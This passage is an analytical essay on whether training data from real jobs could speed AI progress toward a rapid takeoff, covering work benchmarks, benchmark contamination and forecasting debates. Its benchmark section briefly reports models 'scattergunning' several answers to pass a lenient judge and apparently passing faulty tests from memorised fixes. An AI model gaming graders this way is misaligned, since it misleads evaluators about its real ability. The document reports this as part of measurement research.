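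Kokotajlo hoped to avoid most of this by training mainly on short tasks. He guessed that a developer who used 100 trillion short predictions in pre-training would need only 100 million long tasks of a million seconds each, or perhaps fewer. But a million seconds is about seven weeks of full-time work, so 100 million such tasks would take about 14 million person-years. No developer could pay people to demonstrate that much. His approach therefore requires either far fewer than 100 million long tasks or simulations that run much faster than the work itself.

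Physical work also makes practice harder to scale up, because it requires equipment. A developer can run hundreds of thousands of copies of a spreadsheet program at once, but a robot needs a boiler to practise repairing one. Recordings of people also have gaps, since a camera on a plumber's head captures what she sees but not how much resistance she feels as she tightens a joint. Simulation can supply some of that practice if the simulated joint behaves like a real one. O*NET includes many physical tasks, so the coverage calculation is probably too optimistic for them. Davidson's measure of takeoff excludes physical work, and the debaters' forecasts covered only remote jobs. AI could therefore meet either standard without learning to do physical work, but it would transform less of the economy.

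### Whether the real world sets a speed limit

Narayanan argues that AI has to learn much of its work inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast it can develop. A travel-booking agent, for example, encounters situations that its developers didn't foresee. Developers have to wait for these situations to come up before the agent can learn to handle them, and customers may not want to suffer its mistakes.

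He considers the consequences of errors a separate obstacle from the difficulty of collecting data. In his experience, AI tools that research a question and write a report are more useful than agents that shop online, because a reader can ignore a bad paragraph but a mistaken purchase costs money.

Cotra answered that practice in simulations might greatly reduce the need for real-world experience. A model that had practised 10 million times on video games might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work, instead of 10 million, to become a lawyer or an engineer. At $1,000 an example, that would cut the data bill from $10 billion to $10 million for one job, and from $9 trillion to $9 billion for 900 occupations. Her numbers illustrated what developers hope for and were not measured. The CoreCraft result gives some support to her argument, but its gains of a few percentage points are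 far from showing a thousandfold saving in data.

Cotra also disputed Narayanan's explanation of why agents are unreliable. He thinks AI can often do a task without doing it reliably, and that closing this gap will probably take a long time. She thinks the models lack particular abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples, and that once those abilities reach human level, developers might not need huge amounts of data to make an agent reliable at each job. Narayanan accepted that the gap could close quickly in principle, but in April 2025 he had seen no sign that more computing power would close it without new ideas.

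Cotra and Narayanan agreed on several observations that would count against a speed limit. Narayanan said it would be very convincing if developers, working almost entirely in the laboratory, built a real-world skill such as driving a car, planning a wedding or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. An agent that did such work reliably would impress him even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. He would also change his view substantially if, within a year or two, there were a general personal assistant that worked well without special preparation.

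The way reinforcement learning works gives Narayanan's argument some support. Developers will train a model on a task it passes only 2–3% of the time. It can fail that often in a simulation, but no law firm would let it fail that often with clients. Developers therefore have to make the model fairly reliable in simulation before it can start learning from real clients. After that, ordinary use can supply the rare cases that the simulation left out, but only as fast as customers bring them.

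### Recording a thousand workers in every job

Recording people at work avoids those failures, because the people are doing the job. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that occupation within four months (1,000 people times four months is 333 years). Covering O*NET's roughly 900 occupations would take about 900,000 people. Paying them $10,000 each would cost $9 billion, about half the data bill in the middle case.

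Whether 300 years is enough depends on the AI's sample efficiency. If a person becomes competent at a job in three years, the recordings contain over 100 times the experience that person needed. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would have far more than enough, and one that needed 50 times as much experience could still learn the job. Forethought expects AI to match or beat human sample efficiency by that point.

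The same recordings look much less adequate with today's methods. Forethought starts from the objection that current AI would need millions of recorded examples for every job. If each example is one working day, 1,000 people would produce about 83,000 examples in four months. Producing even one million in that time would take 12,000 people per occupation, or nearly 11 million people across all occupations. A developer could record 12,000 accountants, but would run out of people to record in small occupations.

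The 300 years are made up of a thousand four-month recordings, so they don't include any year-long project from start to finish, and they rarely show whether a decision made in the first week turned out well. For some skills, especially those specific to one role, Forethought expects AI to learn more slowly, by following the one person who does the job as an apprentice would. Its four-month figure is also for a world in which everyone cooperates. Allowing for firms that hesitate, Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

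That year begins only after AI has become superintelligent at AI research and has found much more efficient ways to learn. In Forethought's account, developers therefore collect data for most of the economy after the fastest progress has happened. They have to cover AI research first. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, Forethought thinks they may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of that work.

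## What tests on real work show

Most of the gains described so far are on tasks that resemble the training data. A model could master those tasks and still produce work that employers can't use. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents are built from real jobs, so they come closer to testing the finished work employers pay for. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on these tests to rise along with AI's real usefulness. But they consider the tasks so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole profession.

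### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. There are 44 in all, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, any files it needs and a finished product. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

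Other professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's product with the human one without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour, yet two graders agree only 71% of the time. When the test launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human product in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 39.0%.

Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost these comparisons. They most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the human work, and rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic.

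By late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 88.3% on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards that includes 213 of the GDPval tasks OpenAI has published. The leaderboard doesn't include a grading method, which matters because OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts only 66% of the time. The models have almost certainly improved a lot, but 47.6% and 88.3% may not be comparable.

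### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses jobs that clients had already paid for. The team recruited 358 freelancers, mostly to buy samples of their past work, and collected 550 projects. They also gathered some work from outside the freelance platform. After filtering, 240 projects remained, including product designs, architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis. The projects took a person 28.9 hours on average, though half took under 11.5.

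For each project, three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

The best agent at launch, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables they analysed, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. In one typical failure, the video was eight seconds long when the client had asked for eight minutes. The projects Manus completed were cheaper than average, so its 2.5% of projects made up only about 1.2% of the total value.

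The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the top score reached 15.8% in July 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That is a rise from about 6 projects to about 38. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave 16.1% for the same update. The Center also used stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, so the model accounts for only part of the rise.

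### APEX-Agents

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data vendor Mercor built its test by having professionals act out whole projects. Teams of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers spent five to ten days on each invented project, sending emails, doing research and writing up the results for a colleague who played the client. Each project produced a "world" of 166 files on average. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an AI can only do by working through those files.

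Each task has between one and ten criteria, and an AI passes only if it meets all of them. Another model grades the criteria, and its grades matched human labels on 98.5% of those the researchers checked. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score at launch, 24.0%, and GPT-5 scored 18.3%. The scores were low partly because the professionals had made the tasks harder after watching leading models attempt them.

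Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 5 later reached 43.5%. In September 2026, Mercor replaced the test with a revised version that had 240 tasks, clearer specifications and a new judge, and scores rose overall. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard in November with 84.2%, but it is unclear how much of the rise from 24.0% came from the revision.

| Test | Average time for a person | What counts as success | GPT-5 | Best at launch | Best by late November 2026 |
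|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | About 7 hours | An expert rates the work at least as good as a professional's | 39.0% | 47.6% | 88.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 hours | A reasonable client would accept it | 1.7% | 2.5% | 15.8% |
| APEX-Agents | About 1.8 hours | It meets every essential criterion | 18.3% | 24.0% | 84.2% |

### Why the scores disagree

GPT-5's score on GDPval was more than 20 times its score on the Remote Labor Index. Newer models' scores also vary widely between benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% on GDPval and 68.6% on the revised APEX-Agents, while its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index.

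Longer tasks are harder for AI, and win rates on GDPval fell steadily as tasks got longer. But length can't fully explain the differences in scores between benchmarks, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and GPT-5 still did much worse there than on GDPval.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test very different kinds of work. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing the documents, spreadsheets and slides that office workers make. The Remote Labor Index has far more design, video and 3D work, where a model has to look at its output and notice errors such as a house that changes shape between two views. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents being unable to check and correct their own output. As far as outsiders can tell, developers have also been buying far more training environments for office procedures and code than for architecture, so some of the gap may come from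 missing training data.

Strict grading also lowers scores. If a model independently meets each of four criteria 80% of the time, it meets all four only 41% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on an average APEX-Agents task but fully completed only 24.0% of tasks. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report on a model for complex work, describes GDPval as emphasising the quality of the finished product and APEX-Agents as emphasising strict completion of long jobs.

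Tests also differ in how much of the relevant information the model has to find for itself. GDPval requests normally spell out the context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. In the revised APEX-Agents, some of the necessary details are in old emails and messages. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, searched those messages in only about 15% of their attempts, even though they scored much better when they did. A new employee would learn to check them within a week. It looks like a habit that a little fine-tuning could teach, and one that would carry over to most office jobs.

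The setup around a model can change its score without any training. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the freelance projects when it worked through typed commands but 0.8% when it operated a computer screen. Better instructions raised its GDPval win rate by about 5 percentage points. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which compares ways of giving agents access to tools, says its APEX-Agents scores aren't comparable with Mercor's because Mercor runs models at maximum reasoning effort and with newer software.

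We can't tell from these scores where AI stands between Davidson's 20% and 100% of cognitive work, because even a model that scored 100% on every test would be untested on much of an ordinary working week. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on conversations with colleagues, extensive unwritten knowledge or proprietary software. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and anything else that requires working with a client or a team.

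### Training for the test

Developers have good reason to train on tasks that resemble a popular test, since customers read the leaderboards. Hassid and colleagues point out that building the training data after the test reverses the older practice in machine learning, in which researchers collected one set of examples and split it at random into training and test sets.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes the project's tests. Developers build much of their training data for coding in the same way. The problems and their solutions are also public, so the answers may have ended up in a model's pre-training data by accident.

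In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI has rated it "Flawed" on its SWE-bench Verified page since September.

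Those percentages imply at least 82 problems with faulty tests. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98.2% in November, according to Mercor, so it failed only 9 of the 500. If Mercor used the original tests, the model must have passed at least 73 of the faulty ones. It could have done so by reproducing the original repair from memory or by guessing the arbitrary details that a test checks, neither of which is what an employer wants from a programmer.

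New tasks of the same kind offer a check. Mercor wrote 50 for SWE-bench Verified, and four models have scores on both the old and the new ones:

| Model | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.9% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.5% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.8% | 78.7% |

On the new tasks, the two leading models fell to the level of the other two, which suggests that much of their lead was specific to the old problems. If the new tasks were simply harder, all four models should have dropped. But with only 50 new tasks, each is worth two points, so luck could account for part of the pattern.

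Mercor did the same for GDPval, with 132 new tasks. The five models it lists scored 85.9% to 88.3% on the public tasks but 68.7% to 76.4% on the new ones. This drop is harder to interpret because all five models fell, and the new tasks may just be more difficult. Mercor's additions to an academic test called HLE were much easier than the originals, so the company evidently doesn't match difficulty closely. Still, models that scored within 2.4 points of each other on the public tasks were up to 7.7 points apart on the new ones.

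Mercor has its own interest here, since it both runs the benchmark and sells tasks that could be used to train models for it. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* says the company licenses more than 50,000 ready-made tasks from the same network of experts that built the benchmark. There's no evidence that it sells the benchmark tasks themselves, but the original paper released all 480 with their rubrics and model answers, so developers wouldn't need to buy them. The same web page describes the whole dataset as open but later says the full set stays private to keep models from training on it.

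In July 2026 Mercor also noticed that some models were giving several answers to questions that had only one, and that the judge accepted these responses as long as the right answer was among them. The new judge gives this "scattergunning", as Mercor calls it, a zero. That cut some older models' scores by more than 20%, even though the instructions had warned them against it. Bennett and colleagues don't explain why models do this. One plausible cause is training with rubrics that mostly reward answers for what they include, which would encourage it.

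Training on data that resembles a test is legitimate in itself, because practice on realistic tasks is supposed to make a model better at real ones. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 synthetic office tasks, which raised its GDPval rating by 525 points and may well have made it more useful in an office. A score loses its meaning when the model adapts to features of the test, such as its file formats, common question types or lenient grader, faster than it improves at the job. Testing the model on new tasks can detect some of this, and observing what people produce with it can detect more.

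### From scores to output

Even an honest score doesn't translate directly into time saved, because somebody has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a job takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the job when it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) · H

On the GDPval tasks, an expert working alone needed 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's output took 109. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, so it took about 4.5 minutes. Its win rate was 39%, so the expert would have to redo the other 61% of tasks after the review. Counting the model's work, the review and the redone tasks, the average comes to about 360 minutes per task, which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. GPT-4o, an older model with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down.

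At a win rate of 88%, the same formula gives about 162 minutes, or 2.5 times the expert's speed. At 100%, it gives 3.6 times. Beyond that, training can't help much until reviews get shorter or employers skip them. Skipping reviews would be risky in many jobs, because about 3% of GPT-5's losing products were catastrophic mistakes, and the formula leaves out the harm from these.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a more direct measurement from a randomised experiment. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked alone, and others had access to one of 13 language models. They earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work and another $15 if an expert graded it highly.

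With AI, base earnings rose from $0.69 to $1.24 a minute (81.3% before rounding), and grades rose by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Counting bonuses, earnings rose by 146%. Also counting bonuses, they rose by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks, such as interpreting test results, but by only $0.34 on "agentic" tasks, which required several steps with outside tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The $0.34 gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46), though the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't (p = 0.043).

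That difference is weak evidence for buying more environments to teach agentic work, because participants used the models through a plain chat window with little access to tools. The experiment mostly shows that a model doesn't help much with building a spreadsheet when it can't edit the file itself.

Merali also compared older models with newer ones. Each year of progress cut the time for a task by about 8%, and he credits 56% of that improvement to more training compute and 44% to algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress includes better training data, model designs and training methods, so any contribution from job data is part of that 44%. Measuring it separately would require giving one group of workers a model from before it was trained on their kind of work, and another group the same model after that training. Merali didn't have such a pair of models, and Zhao and colleagues, who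 did, didn't test them with workers.

Merali also found that the quality of the models' work rose with training compute when they worked alone, but when people used them, the quality of the final product stayed flat from one model generation to the next. His explanation is that people stop once the work seems good enough. If he's right, fine-tuning a model to a much higher standard could do little to improve the work that reaches the client, at least while people remain in charge of the final version.

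Training data is most plentiful for software, so large effects should appear there first. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). But software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads showed no corresponding increase. At the 180% figure, developers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release than before.

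The extra code may be held up until people review it or decide what is worth building, parts of a programmer's job that training on bug fixes doesn't cover. Releases are also a rough measure, since one can contain anything from a single correction to a year's work. The result suggests that when AI gets very good at one part of a job, the other parts can still limit output. It doesn't show that coding skill has hit a ceiling, and it can't separate the effect of coding data from that of larger models.

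Company accounts give even less direct evidence about the effect of the training data. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That share would miss growing gains at firms that already reported some, because a firm that saved 1% last year and 10% this year would give the same answer both times. It also doesn't distinguish an agent that failed at the work from one that did it well in a company that hadn't yet reorganised around it.

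## The case for a steep rise, and the reply that it is already in the trend

People who expect job data to bring a rapid takeoff think that developers gain more capability per dollar from such data than from larger models, and that developers have only begun to buy the data. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave the main reply in September 2025. He agrees that better training environments will drive much of the coming progress, but he thinks they have been driving progress for some time, so a forecast that extends the existing trend already includes their effect.

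### Fine-tuning can be cheap for what it yields

Researchers compare fine-tuning with scaling alone by converting the effect of fine-tuning into computing power. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training compute to get the same rise in performance without it. Suppose ten times more training compute would raise a model's score on an accounting test by 10 points, and fine-tuning on accounting tasks raises it by 8. The compute-equivalent gain is 10^0.8, or about 6.3. If the original training run cost $200 million, a developer would have to spend about $1.26 billion on a larger run to reach the same score by scaling alone.

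Davidson and colleagues estimated such gains in 2023 for techniques that improve a model after pre-training. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reports that their estimates for a single technique usually fall between 5 and 30. These were rough calculations, and each applies only to the tasks it was made for. A gain of 6.3 in accounting can come with no gain in law. We also cannot safely multiply the gains from two techniques, because both may correct the same mistakes.

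The best-known example at full scale is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about five months after GPT-4.5. Every earlier generation had used far more training compute than the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for fine-tuning. The methods behind reasoning models then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while fine-tuning stays at $2 million.

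GPT-5 scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one scale, compared with 137.6 for the older GPT-4.5. The best models without extended reasoning had been improving by about 6 points a year, so the 12.4-point gain equals about two years of progress at that rate. Part of the gain comes from GPT-5 thinking for longer before it answers.

The saving also applies only to the final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing power to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model, but that would have required more experiments and more high-quality training data than it had time for. It was also under commercial pressure. In Transformer's *Where have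 the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

Epoch expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase the computing power for this kind of fine-tuning tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow in eight months from 1% of the pre-training amount to 100%, the level at which Ord's argument about cost starts to apply. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning, which fits the prediction.

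A cleaner comparison holds the base model fixed. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from the same base as DeepSeek-V3 and released the two less than a month apart. R1 has an ECI score of 139.7 and V3 has 133.1, and their 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. So reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning, together with the longer thinking they made useful, added 6.6 points without a new pre-training run.

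The newsletter ChinaTalk claims that the same is true of some 2026 releases. It says GPT-5.6 shares a base model with GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Opus 5, so all the improvement came from fine-tuning. This account doesn't come from the developers and should be treated as unconfirmed. If it is right about OpenAI, fine-tuning raised the ECI score from 158.7 for GPT-5.5 in April to 161.1 for the strongest version of GPT-5.6 in July, or about 11 points a year, which is close to the pace of the whole field. But the two models' confidence intervals overlap, and the true gain could be anything from almost nothing to twice this estimate.

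These large gains are surprising given how little information reinforcement learning provides. In pre-training, a model gets a correction for every word it predicts, but in reinforcement learning it may get only a single pass or fail for a long attempt at a task. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that the shift to reinforcement learning cut what a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The elicitation view explains the gains, because a model that already has most of a skill needs little information to improve. Where a model doesn't already have most of the skill, developers should expect fine-tuning to cost much more than in these examples.

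### More money, and many jobs at once

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated that AI able to take over a fifth of cognitive work could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Companies would then have good reason to spend far more on improving it. But he also warned that chip production is hard to expand quickly because its supply chain is complex. Data vendors have no such supply chain, and developers can hire a thousand accountants to produce training data much faster than anyone can build a chip factory, so more of the new money could produce progress within months.

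So far, there is no clear sign that spending on data is growing much faster than spending on chips. Sales at Mercor, a data vendor, were higher in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so they at least doubled in about nine months. New AI computing capacity has also been doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Mercor is only one vendor, though, and can't represent the whole market.

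Developers also need chips to train on the data they buy. If a task costs $1,000 and the computing power to train on it costs $2,400, as estimated earlier, a developer that spends 5% of its budget on tasks spends another 12% on training with them. It could increase both almost sixfold before they used up the whole budget, leaving nothing for pre-training or serving customers. After that, buying more data would require buying more chips. Greenblatt's lower estimates of the computing cost would allow a larger increase.

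Training on many jobs at once may matter more than the growth in spending. If a good set of tasks takes nine months to build, fifty teams can build sets for fifty jobs in the same nine months, and the developer can train its next model on all of them, much as DeepSeek merges its specialist models. Pre-training a larger model also improves it at many things, but the developer can't direct the improvement towards the jobs where AI is weakest.

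A reader of *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a 2025 forum post, described AI companies as a pipeline that identifies economically valuable skills their models lack, collects data or builds environments for those skills, and adds these to the next big training run. The reader thought this could automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if AI still learned far less efficiently than people. Training on enough different tasks might also produce "escape velocity", where each new task takes less training than the last until a few examples are enough.

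The essay that prompted this comment, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025), draws the opposite conclusion from the same purchases. Beren compares them with the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers tried to write specialists' knowledge directly into software. He argues that if developers need so many experts and custom environments, their models must still lack the core learning ability of a general intelligence. He thinks covering every skill this way would be extremely expensive and slow, and this made him expect AGI slightly later.

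The commenter gave the pipeline view substantial weight but didn't claim to know which view was right. Even on the pipeline view, a decade is too slow to count as a rapid takeoff, so the pipeline would have to speed up, either because transfer improves as the model learns more jobs or because AI takes over building the data. Another reader doubted that covering tasks one by one would add up to whole jobs, since a long project involves more than its separate tasks.

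### From a fifth of the work to all of it

A takeoff could also be rapid if the last four-fifths of cognitive work isn't much harder for AI than the first fifth. Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do all of it takes 10,000 times more effective compute than training AI to do a fifth, but he also explained why the gap might be far smaller. Chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do a fifth of human cognitive tasks even if evolution had shaped them for it, and human brains have only about three times as many synapses as theirs. Training a model three times larger on three times as much data takes roughly ten times the compute.

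He also pointed out that it is hard to automate a fifth of a job, because the tasks depend on each other and companies usually take decades to reorganise work so that a machine can do part of it. If AI improves faster than companies can reorganise, a system may need to be nearly good enough to do the whole job before it can readily take over a fifth of it.

Job data could make this last stretch even steeper. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks, and AI has an independent 80% chance of having learned each one. AI can then do all ten tasks in about 11% of jobs. That share rises to 35% if the chance is 90%, and to 60% if it is 95%. If a developer added tasks at a steady pace, AI would be able to do few whole jobs for a long time, and then many more in quick succession.

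The missing tasks will probably be those that are hardest to demonstrate or grade, such as calming an angry client. They won't be scattered at random, and the same kind of task may be missing from hundreds of jobs. Davidson made a similar objection to his own comparison with chimpanzees, which treats intelligence as a single scale even though AI may be much better suited to some tasks than to others. He noted that machines have automated perhaps more than 80% of the cognitive work done in 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to being able to do the rest.

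### Greenblatt's reply

Some people told Greenblatt that developers had scaled up reinforcement learning using poor environments, so ability would jump once they got good ones. He thinks a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 already came from better environments.

In his view, large advances keep the trend straight. Progress would have slowed without each one, even though it looks to people inside an AI company as though it will make progress leap ahead. If researchers had no promising ideas for making AI much more capable, he would take that as a sign of a slowdown. He thinks they have kept finding enough advances because companies keep increasing their efforts exponentially.

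He counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that broke the trend massively. One was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that showed what neural networks could do at a larger scale. The other, less certainly, was the scaling-up of pre-training that began with GPT-1. That suggests one break every ten years, although he would also accept one every seven or twenty. At one per decade, the chance of at least one in the next three years is about a quarter. A jump is therefore a real possibility, but his argument gives no particular reason to expect better environments to cause it.

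One objection Greenblatt considers is that companies may have only recently begun to take the quality of environments seriously, so their earlier progress didn't depend on it. He replies that the people and money now going into environments came from other projects that were probably almost as useful, and that companies have always shifted their efforts in this way. He accepts that environments could turn out to be a far better use of resources than anything else, which would push progress above the trend, but he saw no good public evidence for that.

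Another objection is that companies keep botching their largest training runs, and that AI ability will jump once they stop. Greenblatt expects them to keep botching some, because each big run uses more chips than the last and often a new data centre. He also doubts that fixing the problem could help more than a fourfold increase in effective compute, since a company could avoid most of the trouble by training at a quarter of the scale. He says even a fourfold increase is only about half a year of progress.

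Fourfold every half year is sixteenfold a year. At that pace, a compute-equivalent gain of 5 is worth about seven months of progress, a gain of 30 about 15 months, and the tenfold saving in pre-training behind GPT-5 about ten months. These are big gains for a single company, but each gives the field a one-time advance of about 15 months at most. A lasting change in pace would take a steady supply of gains beyond those already in the trend. But at sixteenfold a year, the field would cross Davidson's gap of 10,000 in about three years and four months. If his best guess about the gap is right, progress may be fast enough for a rapid takeoff even without a jump.

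Greenblatt also discusses a reported advance at OpenAI in checking answers, which had helped a model reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He guesses that it would add less than three months of progress in software engineering. Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without the same advance. The last objection is that AI will soon build its own environments. He agrees that this could speed up progress but expects it to happen gradually.

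He concedes that better environments will be "a big deal", though he thinks they probably won't be the main cause of progress. In his view, companies could sensibly spend about as much on an environment as on the computing power to train with it, and they will learn to build better environments for the same money. He also admits that at the start of 2025 he was too optimistic about how much reinforcement learning would speed up progress.

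His reply assumes that companies quickly move resources to their best use, and this is its weak point. One reader objected that companies are short of people and of capacity to test ideas, so they could miss a much better use of money for some time. Another thought that only Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI's chatbots before reinforcement learning became widespread, that it had taken Anthropic a year and a half, and that Google hadn't caught up in more than two years. This reader therefore expected companies to need about two years to learn to do reinforcement learning well, which would be in 2026 or 2027, after the period Greenblatt's trend describes.

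### How separate advances add up to a straight line

Gains from training on a fixed set of tasks tend to follow an S-curve, but many such curves can combine into steady progress. Suppose each advance, such as a new family of environments, adds 0.5 points to an index in its first half-year, then 1.5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 in the next four, for a total of 7. If one advance starts every half-year, five are always under way, and together they add 7 points every half-year, or 14 a year.

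The table gives the total gain in each half-year after the pattern of new advances changes:

| New advances | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every half-year, as before | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| Three at once, then one every half-year | 8 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 63 |
| Three at once, then none for a year, then one every half-year | 8 | 9.5 | 11 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 49 |
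| Two every half-year | 7.5 | 9 | 12 | 13.5 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 84 |
| No new ones | 6.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

Starting two extra advances at once produces a jump equal to a year of progress, and then the old pace returns. If a company gets those advances by doing the next year's work early, the same jump is followed by a slump, and the company ends up where it would have been anyway. A forecaster who looked only at the first three half-years could easily mistake the jump for a takeoff.

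Progress stays faster only if new advances keep arriving at a higher rate, or if each becomes larger. Better transfer would make them larger, because data for one job would also improve performance at others. A developer that bought data for fifty jobs at once could produce a jump, but it would then need to find many more jobs of similar value to sustain the pace. In the bottom row, no new advances start, yet progress continues for two years on those already under way. A ceiling could therefore be in place well before the index levels off.

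### What happened after September 2025

Over the following year the ECI rose almost exactly as Greenblatt expected. Between September 2024 and August 2025 the best score went from 136.6 to 150.0, a rate of 14.8 points a year. By June 2026 it had reached 162.5, a rate of 14.9. The rate held steady while developers bought more and better environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's page for the model, which brings the rate since GPT-5 to about 16.

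The newest scores fit his argument less well. Bogaart and colleagues reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. Epoch's earlier trend predicts 168.0 for that date, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1, so the score is almost at the top of the expected range and about five months ahead of the trend. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has matched it, which makes it less likely that Fable 5.2 is an outlier. But it takes more than one high reading to establish a new trend, and larger pre-training runs may have contributed as much to these scores as fine-tuning did.

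Supporters of a steep rise have better evidence from 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Greenblatt describes the effect of reasoning models as somewhat above trend, which seems an understatement if the pace nearly doubled. His forecast was right for the following year, but he was extending a trend that had recently become steeper, probably in part because of fine-tuning.

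Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines that change more closely. Progress sped up on three of its four measures: the ECI, the time horizons published by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. The exception among the four measures was WeirdML, where a model has only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions.

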